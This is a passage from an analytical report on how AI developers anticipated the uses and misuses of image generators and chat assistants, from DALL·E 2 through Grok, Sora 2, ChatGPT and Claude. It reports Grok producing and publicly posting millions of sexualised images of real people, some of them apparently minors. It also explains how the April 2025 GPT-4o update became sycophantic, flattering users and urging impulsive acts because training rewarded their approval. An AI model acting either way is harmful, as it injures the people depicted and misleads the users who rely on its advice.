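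Casper and colleagues found Reddit posts from users who had tried to get pornography out of DALL·E 2 with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit" and had often been banned for it. The researchers knew of no clear case in which anyone had produced particularly offensive content. The DALL·E 2 preview was therefore a successful test of OpenAI's safeguards, but it gave little indication of what people would make with a similar model that lacked them.

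### Stable Diffusion and a filter that users could switch off

In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released the weights of a similar model, Stable Diffusion. The company confirmed that DALL·E 2 was a principal inspiration. It published a model card and a licence with the weights, and said it hoped people would use the model in an ethical, moral and legal way. It had planned to start giving the weights on 22 August to people who signed up with an email address and a reason for wanting them, but someone leaked them a few days earlier. In September the model-sharing site Hugging Face opened access to everyone without registration, though its own interface automatically filtered sexual content. Free public access to a comparable model came less than five months after OpenAI's guarded preview.

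Stability AI also supplied a safety filter, but Casper and colleagues report that it did not work very well and that users could simply disable it. Users could have disabled a more accurate filter too, because in a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion the filter is a separate piece of software that inspects the finished image on the user's own computer. DALL·E 2's filters run on OpenAI's computers, so the user receives either a picture that has passed the checks or a refusal. Stable Diffusion's filter cannot stop someone who wants to make nude images, though it is still useful to people who want to avoid seeing them by accident.

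Removing sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI did, is harder to undo because it changes what the model learns. But people can train an open-weight model further. By the autumn of 2022, they could use tools that required no programming to teach Stable Diffusion what a particular person looked like from three to five pictures. Earlier methods needed far more photographs, or more skill and time.

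Stability AI built a filter to block sexual images, so it almost certainly expected some users to want them. It is less clear how common it expected such images to be, or whether it had considered images of real people in particular. Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography, including one named after Stable Diffusion, for breaking its rules on intimate images shared without consent.

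### Sexual deepfakes before Grok

The likely misuse was foreseeable from earlier tools. *Deepfakes* are realistic AI-made images or videos of real people. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them featuring women. They say that political action and research still often focused on misinformation, which makes sense to them because fake news is the kind of deepfake that most threatens people in power.

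Later counts show a large problem but are difficult to trace to any one model. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million total downloads of deepfake pornography apps. Downloads are a poor measure of how many images people made, because one person may delete an app after a minute and another may use it every day. The total also does not separate apps by the model they use, so it cannot show how much of the problem Stability AI's release caused.

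People also misused image generators run by large companies. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on 4chan and X, where one post reportedly drew more than 47 million views before it was removed. Microsoft responded by changing the image model in its Designer product. Stability AI could not have made such a change to copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

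### Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owned. Users could ask the account to alter someone's photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly, where the person pictured might find it. X also offered a new "Edit image" feature.

xAI had already decided to allow some sexual content, introducing a "Spicy Mode" for it in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Cases of people using Grok to put women in bikinis or lingerie had surfaced that May, seven months before the episode that made headlines. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This position put all the responsibility on the user, even though Grok both made the pictures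 and posted them.

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Many users were asking it to undress women and children. Some requests had little to do with ordinary sexual interest. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of a woman an immigration officer had killed, and accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

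### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the most widely quoted estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated over 11 days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled these counts up to estimate totals for the full set.

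- Sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 65%, and 65% of 4.6 million is about 3 million
- Sexualised images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5%, and 0.5% of 4.6 million is about 23,000

With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the first estimate. It affects the second more, because that estimate is based on a count of only 101. Another random sample could easily have given a total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

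The estimate of 3 million depends more on the definition of a sexualised image than on chance. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the total includes altered photographs of real people, pictures of invented people and, presumably, pictures that users requested of themselves as a joke. It would therefore be wrong to describe all 3 million as non-consensual. The classifier will also have made some mistakes, particularly in judging whether someone is 17 or 19.

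Two other teams reached broadly similar results with different methods. The *New York Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in "minimal attire".

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
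|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | sexualised women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | anyone sexualised | 65% |

The newspaper's share corresponds to about 1.8 million images in nine days. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so women in minimal attire account for about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. The periods and definitions differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it makes a large error in any one classifier less likely.

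CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of 1,625 requests for abusive images, covers the prompts that CCDH left out. Women were the subject of 72% of the requests, and nearly all of those were sexual. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate them in other ways, for example by making them look "gross" or dressing them as terrorists. Because CIR selected only abusive requests, its sample cannot show what share of Grok's use was abusive.

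AI Forensics also found that 6% of Grok's images showed public figures. About a third of these were political figures, or about 2% of all the images, while more than half of the images showed people wearing little clothing. OpenAI's 2022 list covered both disinformation and explicit content, but a developer that relied on it without considering how common each would be could easily have focused mostly on fake pictures of politicians.

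These counts cover only public posts on X, but Grok's separate app and website let users make images in private. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, had found that people used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. CCDH's figure does not directly contradict him, because its definition included images of children in bikinis, but such an image of a real child is serious abuse even if the child does not appear naked.

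### What X and the regulators did

X restricted the feature in two steps. Around 8 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, but those users could still make abusive ones. On 14 January it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the new rule did not cover the app or the website. X and xAI did not respond to the *New York Times*. In a 6 January post that did not mention the images, X's head of product had said that engagement over four days was the highest in the company's history.

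Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X was required to write under EU law mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The article is an opinion piece that argues for strict enforcement, but the omission of Grok is a matter of record. X's reports therefore contain no forecast of Grok's misuse to compare with what happened.

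The European Commission announced a formal investigation of X on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Among other things, it is examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. It had reached no decision by early December. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened its own investigation on 12 January. In October it suspended the parts about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content, and it had not issued provisional findings (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

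The EU also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that developers put on the market without reasonable safety measures against it. A developer can therefore break the rule without intending the use. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

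### Sora 2 and consent

OpenAI had launched a video generator, Sora 2, three months before the surge on X. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos as new risks, and OpenAI designed the launch to address them. It admitted users by invitation, restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people, and blocked videos of public figures. Users could appear in videos only if they had opted in through a feature called "cameo", which also let them control how others used their likeness.

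| System | First users | Use of real people's likenesses | Where the safeguards ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | about 400 chosen people | OpenAI asked users not to share realistic faces | OpenAI's computers |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | anyone with the weights | users could train it on a few photographs | the user's own computer |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | invited users | only people who had opted in | OpenAI's computers |
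| Grok on X, December 2025 | users of X | users could ask for edits of anyone's photograph | xAI's computers |

Sora's cameo feature records who has agreed to be depicted, which an ordinary filter cannot determine by inspecting the finished image. Musk's bikini picture and a stranger's picture of a classmate may come from almost identical requests, and the difference between them is whether the person in the photograph agreed. Without a record of consent, the developer has to refuse this kind of edit for everyone, including people who want it for themselves.

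OpenAI also tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden videos. The safeguards stopped 98.4% of the unsafe sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and 96.0% of those that did not. The lowest figure was 95.1%, for violence and gore. The results don't include an estimate of how many users would try to make such videos. The card also doesn't mention copyright, one of the six headings in 2022, although people who make short films have obvious reasons to borrow characters and scenes from existing films.

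### How OpenAI stated the risks in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published on 8 September, is more specific than the list of 2022. OpenAI names greater realism as the main new danger, because it could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including sexual and political ones. The company again tested the system with prompts designed to defeat it. The two versions of the model showed the user an unsafe image in 1.09% and 1.41% of these tests, compared with 1.64% for the previous model, but the differences were not statistically significant.

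OpenAI points out that these percentages do not represent ordinary use. The 2022 figure of 0.05% described images that real users, few of whom had bad intentions, downloaded or shared, while the 1.09% describes how the system responds to people who are all trying to break the rules. Estimating how many harmful images reach users requires both the failure rate and the number of attempts, and OpenAI gives only the failure rate.

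The number of attempts matters a great deal at OpenAI's scale. People make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, according to a company figure in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, there would be 300,000 attempts a week, and a failure rate of 1.09% would let through about 3,270 unsafe images. If one request in 100 resembled them, the total would be about 327,000. The card is compatible with both assumptions.

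The card does contain some evidence of learning from use. OpenAI says it looked at how harms appeared in practice and changed its tests to measure actual harmful results instead of whether an image matched a category on a list. The card also covers a danger that is not among the six headings of 2022, which is that someone might use images to get around the filters on text. To test for this, OpenAI had the model write out answers to biology and hacking questions inside an image. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk, but the company applied its biological safeguards anyway.

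### Ordinary uses

Developers expected people to use image generators for art and entertainment, and as far as anyone can tell, they were right. Sam Altman called DALL·E 2 the "most delightful thing to play with" the company had made. OpenAI also listed economic effects among the risks, which implies that it expected people to use the pictures for work, although the first preview barred commercial use. Four years later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* quoted a customer who praised the new model for film and advertising. The system card also describes improvements in making infographics and templates and in editing existing pictures.

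This evidence is weaker than the evidence on misuse. A customer's praise in a launch post is advertising, and the weekly total does not separate birthday cards from product photographs or school projects. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company predicted the main benign uses in the right proportions.

Critics also made a forecast in 2022, when Casper and colleagues said they were not convinced that general access to image generators had any fundamental social benefit besides entertainment. The three billion images generated each week suggest that people find the tools more useful than that, or at least more enjoyable. This figure does not show whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people in the sexual images, most of whom get nothing from the technology.

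### Knowing about a harm and releasing anyway

Wider testing or a small first release can give a developer the information it needs to foresee a misuse. But if a developer foresees the misuse and decides to accept the risk and release the model anyway, more forecasting will not necessarily change that decision. This was mostly OpenAI's situation in 2022. It knew that DALL·E 2 could cause harm and might encourage imitators, and it accepted some of that risk in return for what it hoped to learn.

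Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, gave Vox two reasons for releasing the system. The first was that a limited release reveals problems nobody can predict, so "it's valuable to get in contact with reality". The second was that some OpenAI researchers were keen to release it because they saw others catching up. Vox's reporter doubted the first reason because developers already knew about many of the problems. The second is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own warning that a preview could encourage rivals to invest. If it does, releasing the system because rivals are close is likely to speed them up further.

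OpenAI could reply that somebody else would have released such a model anyway. Casper and colleagues accept that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but argue that a delay would still have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. That delay might have been short, since the students who copied GPT-2 needed only months and Stability AI was similarly quick. It would also have helped only if people had used it to prepare for sexual images of private individuals, and political attention at the time was mostly on disinformation.

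The case against xAI depends less on prediction. Its staff may not have guessed in December that a joke by Musk would lead to millions of images in nine days, and nobody seems to have published such a forecast. But the misuse had been public since May, and by the first days of January anyone could see it on Grok's own account. Vergnolle argues that the company had removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The court cases may test her reading of its motives. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026, five months after X announced its restrictions.

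## What people came to use ChatGPT and similar assistants for, 2022 to 2026

Grok posted its pictures on a public network, where outsiders could count them. Most conversations with a chat assistant are private and break no rules, so usually only the developer can see what they are about. OpenAI and Anthropic have published large studies of these conversations since 2025. Their findings can be compared with what OpenAI's staff expected when they launched ChatGPT, and with a 2023 numerical forecast of which work tasks language models could speed up.

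### A launch with few expectations

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) explained how it had trained the model and listed its weaknesses, including sometimes writing plausible but wrong answers, using too many words, and guessing what an unclear question meant instead of asking. One sample conversation showed ChatGPT helping a programmer with faulty code, but the post did not predict who would use it or what for. OpenAI hoped that feedback would reveal unknown problems, and ran a contest for useful reports with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

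Coverage and precision can't be scored without a list of expected uses. However, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached 1 million users within five days. A year later, Business Insider reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had written that the team expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with the next model, GPT-4.

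OpenAI's staff reasonably expected little from ChatGPT because the technology was not new. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) draws on interviews with four people who worked on it. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on OpenAI's API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT differed little from its predecessors in raw ability on standard tests but was easier to use.

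OpenAI's safety review relied on the same comparison with GPT-3.5. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team did not regard ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and also produced the kinds of unwanted output that testers had found in ChatGPT. The team worried most about invented facts, but released ChatGPT after limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

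When deciding whether to release the full GPT-2, OpenAI had also compared it with the previous version. In ChatGPT's case, the comparison covered the models' answers but didn't account for the change in audience. The API was mainly for software developers, while anyone could use ChatGPT. A model can gain new uses when different people use it, even if its answers stay the same. Schulman, for example, admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics and care about them. Leike thought it was very hard to foresee everything that would happen after a release, and put more faith in monitoring and reacting.

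### What people asked ChatGPT

The best evidence of what ChatGPT's users wanted is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and one member, David Deming, is a Harvard economist. They randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. An AI model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the conversation as context. No researcher read the users' messages, but the team tested the sorting on a separate set of conversations that people had also classified.

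| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% |
| – of which tutoring and teaching | 10.2% |
| Writing | 28.1% |
| – of which editing or critiquing the user's own text | 10.6% |
| – of which translation | 4.5% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% |

OpenAI's 2019 forecast for GPT-2 matches this table fairly well. OpenAI listed writing assistants, translation and "more capable dialogue agents", a category that covers almost all the other uses but doesn't specify what people would discuss with the agents. It did not list tutoring or looking up facts, which together make up roughly three in ten messages.

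More than half of the writing messages sent to ChatGPT asked it to edit or translate text the user supplied. OpenAI's early discussions of misuse had mostly concerned text that a model produces from scratch, such as fake news and spam. Most writing use was therefore quite unlike the cases OpenAI had tested in 2019, but that does not make the warnings wrong, since a propagandist can also ask for a translation.

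The mix of uses changed quickly. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but other messages grew eightfold. About two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time, and the rest from differences between those groups. So a developer that knew exactly what its customers were doing could still have predicted poorly what the same customers would do a year later.

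### What the ChatGPT figures leave out

The study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations and everything other companies build on its API. A bank's customer-service chatbot built on the API could handle millions of conversations without affecting the table.

OpenAI has since published follow-up data that use the same classifications. According to its notes on method, these data also exclude people who say they are under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI deactivated or banned. These exclusions protect privacy, but they probably also remove a disproportionate share of the most sensitive and harmful uses. People have more reason to delete a conversation about something painful than one about a recipe, and banned accounts are more likely than most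 to have been used for fraud.

The categories also split activities that a teacher or doctor might want to count together. The 10.2% for tutoring and teaching includes pupils who want help understanding their homework and presumably some who want the assistant to do it for them. OpenAI warned about fraudulent student essays in its 2020 GPT-3 paper, but the table can't show how common they became, because a request for an essay could also count as writing.

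By 2026, the broad pattern of use had changed less than the number of users. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users and that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April. These figures again cover only individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, also excludes Codex, by then the name of OpenAI's coding product. It warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

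### Why Claude's figures look so different

Anthropic published a report on the use of Claude on the same day in September 2025 as OpenAI's study, and the uses it found were very different. Coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai, the consumer website, and 44% of API traffic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The Information compared the two studies and noted that more than half of Claude's users used it for work-related tasks, while ChatGPT's use was mostly personal.

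The gap persisted into 2026. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations from one week in February and found that 35% of those on Claude.ai were for computing and mathematical tasks. That is about eight times the share of programming in the ChatGPT study, although the two companies measured slightly different things.

Part of the explanation is that Claude attracted a more technical group of users. In April 2026 Anthropic began a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of their Claude use. Anthropic's June report (2026) found that about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical occupations, which employ only 4% of American workers, and that 12% were women. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by July 2025, 52% of the ChatGPT users whose first names OpenAI could classify had typically feminine names. Anthropic's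 survey excluded infrequent users and relied on people choosing to respond, so it may exaggerate how technical Claude's users are.

The companies' usage figures also cover different products. A programmer who switches from pasting code into Claude.ai to using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is still counted in a different part of Anthropic's published figures, while one who switches from ChatGPT to Codex drops out of OpenAI's consumer figures. Such switching may help explain why technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to mid-2025, when coding tools were spreading rapidly.

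OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so a long discussion about a marriage counts for more in OpenAI's figures. They also use different categories. OpenAI sorts messages by topic, while Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, a database of what people do in around 800 American occupations. OpenAI might count a request to fix a formula in a household budget as a calculation, and Anthropic might count it as an accountant's or programmer's task.

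Claude's use has become somewhat more like ChatGPT's. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes the change partly to more casual users signing up and partly to students being on holiday. In the spring, personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for less help with business correspondence and more with medical questions, investments and emotional support.

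OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how people's use changes with experience, but they measured it differently. OpenAI followed groups of ChatGPT users over time and found that they became more likely to discuss personal matters the longer they stayed. Anthropic compared people who had joined Claude at different times. Those who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal use, compared with 44% for the newest users. This gap may exist because Claude's early users were unusually technical and those who had lost interest were not counted.

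Researchers who use these records to study the whole economy face the same difficulty. The paper *Who Uses AI?* (2026) warns that a change in a platform's figures may reflect who has adopted it as well as what AI can do. It also cites survey data in which the top 5% of tasks make up 19% of generative AI use, compared with 57% in chat data. A developer's logs are good evidence about its own customers, but either company would have been wrong about the other's customers if it had relied on its own logs.

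### "GPTs are GPTs", a forecast with numbers

Developers rarely attach numbers to their expectations, but *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper that OpenAI staff helped write, did so for thousands of work tasks. (The second "GPT" stands for "general-purpose technology", a term economists use for inventions such as electricity.) Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and two colleagues asked whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. Their main score, called β, has three possible values:

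- 1 if a language model could do this on its own
- 0.5 if it would need additional software built around it
- 0 if it could not do so in either case

An occupation's *exposure* is the average score of its tasks. If an occupation had four equally important tasks that scored 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, its exposure would be 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. This would not mean that half of such jobs will disappear, or that anyone will use AI for half of the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same point about the published scores, which do not record workers completing tasks with AI.

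In a study published by Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory later compared the scores with what people had done with Claude. They found that 97% of the observed use involved tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. Tasks with a score of 1 accounted for 68% of use, and tasks with a score of 0 for 3%. Coverage by cases, the measure used for warnings of misuse, was therefore very high.

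The result is less impressive because so much of Claude's use is coding. The 2023 scores imply that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, so usage data from a platform full of programmers was almost certain to match them. Nurses or electricians would be a harder test, but they account for little of the data.

The forecast does much worse on precision. Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs. If all of these were among the 94% of tasks rated feasible, Claude covered about 35% of the feasible tasks (33 ÷ 94). The share of tasks with any use is probably higher, because their measure counts only work-related use above a minimum level and gives half weight to tasks that people do together with Claude.

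One task Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. The 2023 paper gave it a score of 1, and they still think a language model could speed it up. The law, pharmacies' software or the need for a person to check the result may be preventing its use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds that people may leave a suitable task to humans because of limited access or low demand. The prediction is therefore better described as unobserved than as false, especially as the evidence comes from one company's product and some pharmacies may use another.

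Other comparisons also find that the 2023 scores are higher than observed use, though the two often agree on which occupations rank near the top. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calculated an average exposure across occupations of 14.5% from Claude's records, compared with 31.5% in the 2023 scores. For data entry clerks, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) lists an observed figure of 67.1%, from Claude, and a 2023 score of 89.3%. That paper's own method, which has AI models rate jobs using evidence, produced scores between 39.4% and 51.5%. Measured against Claude's figure, the 2023 score was about 22 percentage points too high, and the newer scores were about 16 to 28 points too low.

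Massenkoff and McCrory built their measure of observed exposure partly from the 2023 scores, and gave an occupation credit only for tasks that those scores rated as feasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* points out that a measure built this way is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. The measure also cannot reveal uses that the 2023 paper wrongly ruled out. The 97% figure does not have this problem, because it comes from sorting all observed use by score.

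Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, although people often treat exposure as a forecast of job losses. They found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. Some may have stayed in their jobs or returned to education instead.

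*GPTs are GPTs* was a good guide to the kinds of work people would bring to a chat assistant. It made no forecast of how much of that work they would bring by a given date, and it was a poor guide to that. It also covered only work, and more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages in 2025 were not about work, including the conversations that caused OpenAI the most trouble that year.

### Personal advice and attachment

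Emotional support appears to be a much more common use of chatbots in some kinds of evidence than in others. An article in *Harvard Business Review* named "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora. In the logs, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. People are probably more likely to post about a conversation that helped them through a divorce than about one on removing a stain.

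But the 1.9% is probably too low as a measure of all personal advice. Advice about health and self-care falls under practical guidance, and a request to draft a message to an estranged brother could count as writing. Gizmodo notes that other researchers, including the children's media group Common Sense Media, seem to think companionship is far more common than OpenAI estimates. Studies of teenagers could easily produce higher numbers, because OpenAI's follow-up data exclude users who report being under 18.

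In a broader division of the messages, OpenAI classed 49% as "asking", meaning that the user wanted information or advice, 40% as "doing", such as drafting a text, and 11% as "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play. Most of the questions are probably harmless, but a user who trusts ChatGPT's advice on a recipe may later ask it whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine.

OpenAI had known about the risk of attachment since the dispute over AI Dungeon in 2021, and by early 2025 it had researchers studying emotional reliance. But their work was not part of the tests that a new version of ChatGPT had to pass before release.

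### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users rather than be honest or give good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

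The cause was partly how OpenAI trains its models. During one stage of training, the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

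An invented example shows how this can change the result. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight of *w* and quality has the remaining weight, the totals are:

- Frank answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

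Training rewards the frank answer as long as approval counts for less than a third of the total. Above that, it rewards flattery, although nobody has asked for it. The real system has many more signals, and OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, including changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to confirm their impression. It decided to trust the users' reactions and launched the update.

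That A/B test could not have settled the matter, because users may approve of flattery that harms them. A person told that a reckless business plan is brilliant may well press the thumbs-up button and discover the mistake only after spending the money. YouTube had similarly assumed in 2012 that longer viewing meant happier viewers. OpenAI admitted in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

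OpenAI noticed the problem soon after releasing the update. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a very large number could have received advice from the flattering version.

### Did OpenAI fail to foresee personal advice?

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but it had not treated personal advice as a common enough use to test for before a launch.

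In the year to June 2025, work messages on ChatGPT grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold, from starting shares of 47% and 53%. Total messages therefore grew nearly sixfold (0.47 × 3.4 + 0.53 × 8 ≈ 5.8). A use whose share stayed the same would have had almost six times as many messages by the end of the year, and one whose share halved would still have had almost three times as many. A team that tracked only percentages could have missed this growth.

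By mid-2024, more than half of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. OpenAI had the logs, so even without predicting every kind of personal conversation, it could see that many customers were no longer using ChatGPT as an office tool.

OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A lonely person who asks ChatGPT for advice and follows it is using the product as intended, but may be harmed if the advice is bad. A list of forbidden uses offers little protection against this, because OpenAI can hardly ban people from asking what to do about their lives.

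### How a small share becomes a large number

ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure that United Nations University uses in an article on the study. At that volume, the two small categories in the table are enormous:

- Programming: 4.2% × 2.5 billion = 105 million messages a day
- Relationships and personal reflection: 1.9% × 2.5 billion = 47.5 million messages a day

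If ChatGPT answered 99% of the messages about relationships and personal reflection well, it would still give about 475,000 poor answers a day. Most would probably do no harm, since people ignore bad advice from friends all the time. But someone who asks whether their family is plotting against them has no check as quick as running code, which often shows a programmer that it is wrong.

The most serious cases can be too rare to appear in such a table. A use that accounts for a million messages a day is 0.04% of the total and would round to 0.0%. So would the highest estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for conversations about self-harm, 110,000 in a year. If, for illustration, one user in a thousand were in a state in which flattery could be dangerous, that would have been 500,000 people a week when OpenAI released the April update, and a million by August 2026. A developer should therefore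 not dismiss a use because its percentage is small.

After restoring the old version, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and give feedback. Two and a half years after releasing ChatGPT to the public, the company said personal advice would become "a more meaningful part of our safety work".

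## Influence operations, fraud and hacking with chat models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI was testing for deliberate misuse well before it tested for flattery. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described how propagandists and hackers might use the model. In February 2024 it began publishing accounts of people it had caught misusing its products. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar accounts. There is far more evidence about the misuse of chat models than there was about the misuse of GPT-2.

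### Two forecasts from early 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how language models might change covert campaigns to sway opinion. The team came from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and had held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They expected changes in who runs the campaigns, the tactics they use and the content they spread. They were highly confident that propagandists would find the models useful, but unsure exactly how they would use them. They attached no probabilities to the changes they listed, and described their projections about the technology as "not intended as explicit forecasts".

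Part of the argument concerned cost. A campaign can pay people to write posts, or pay them to check posts that a model has written. If running the model costs almost nothing, the model saves money whenever

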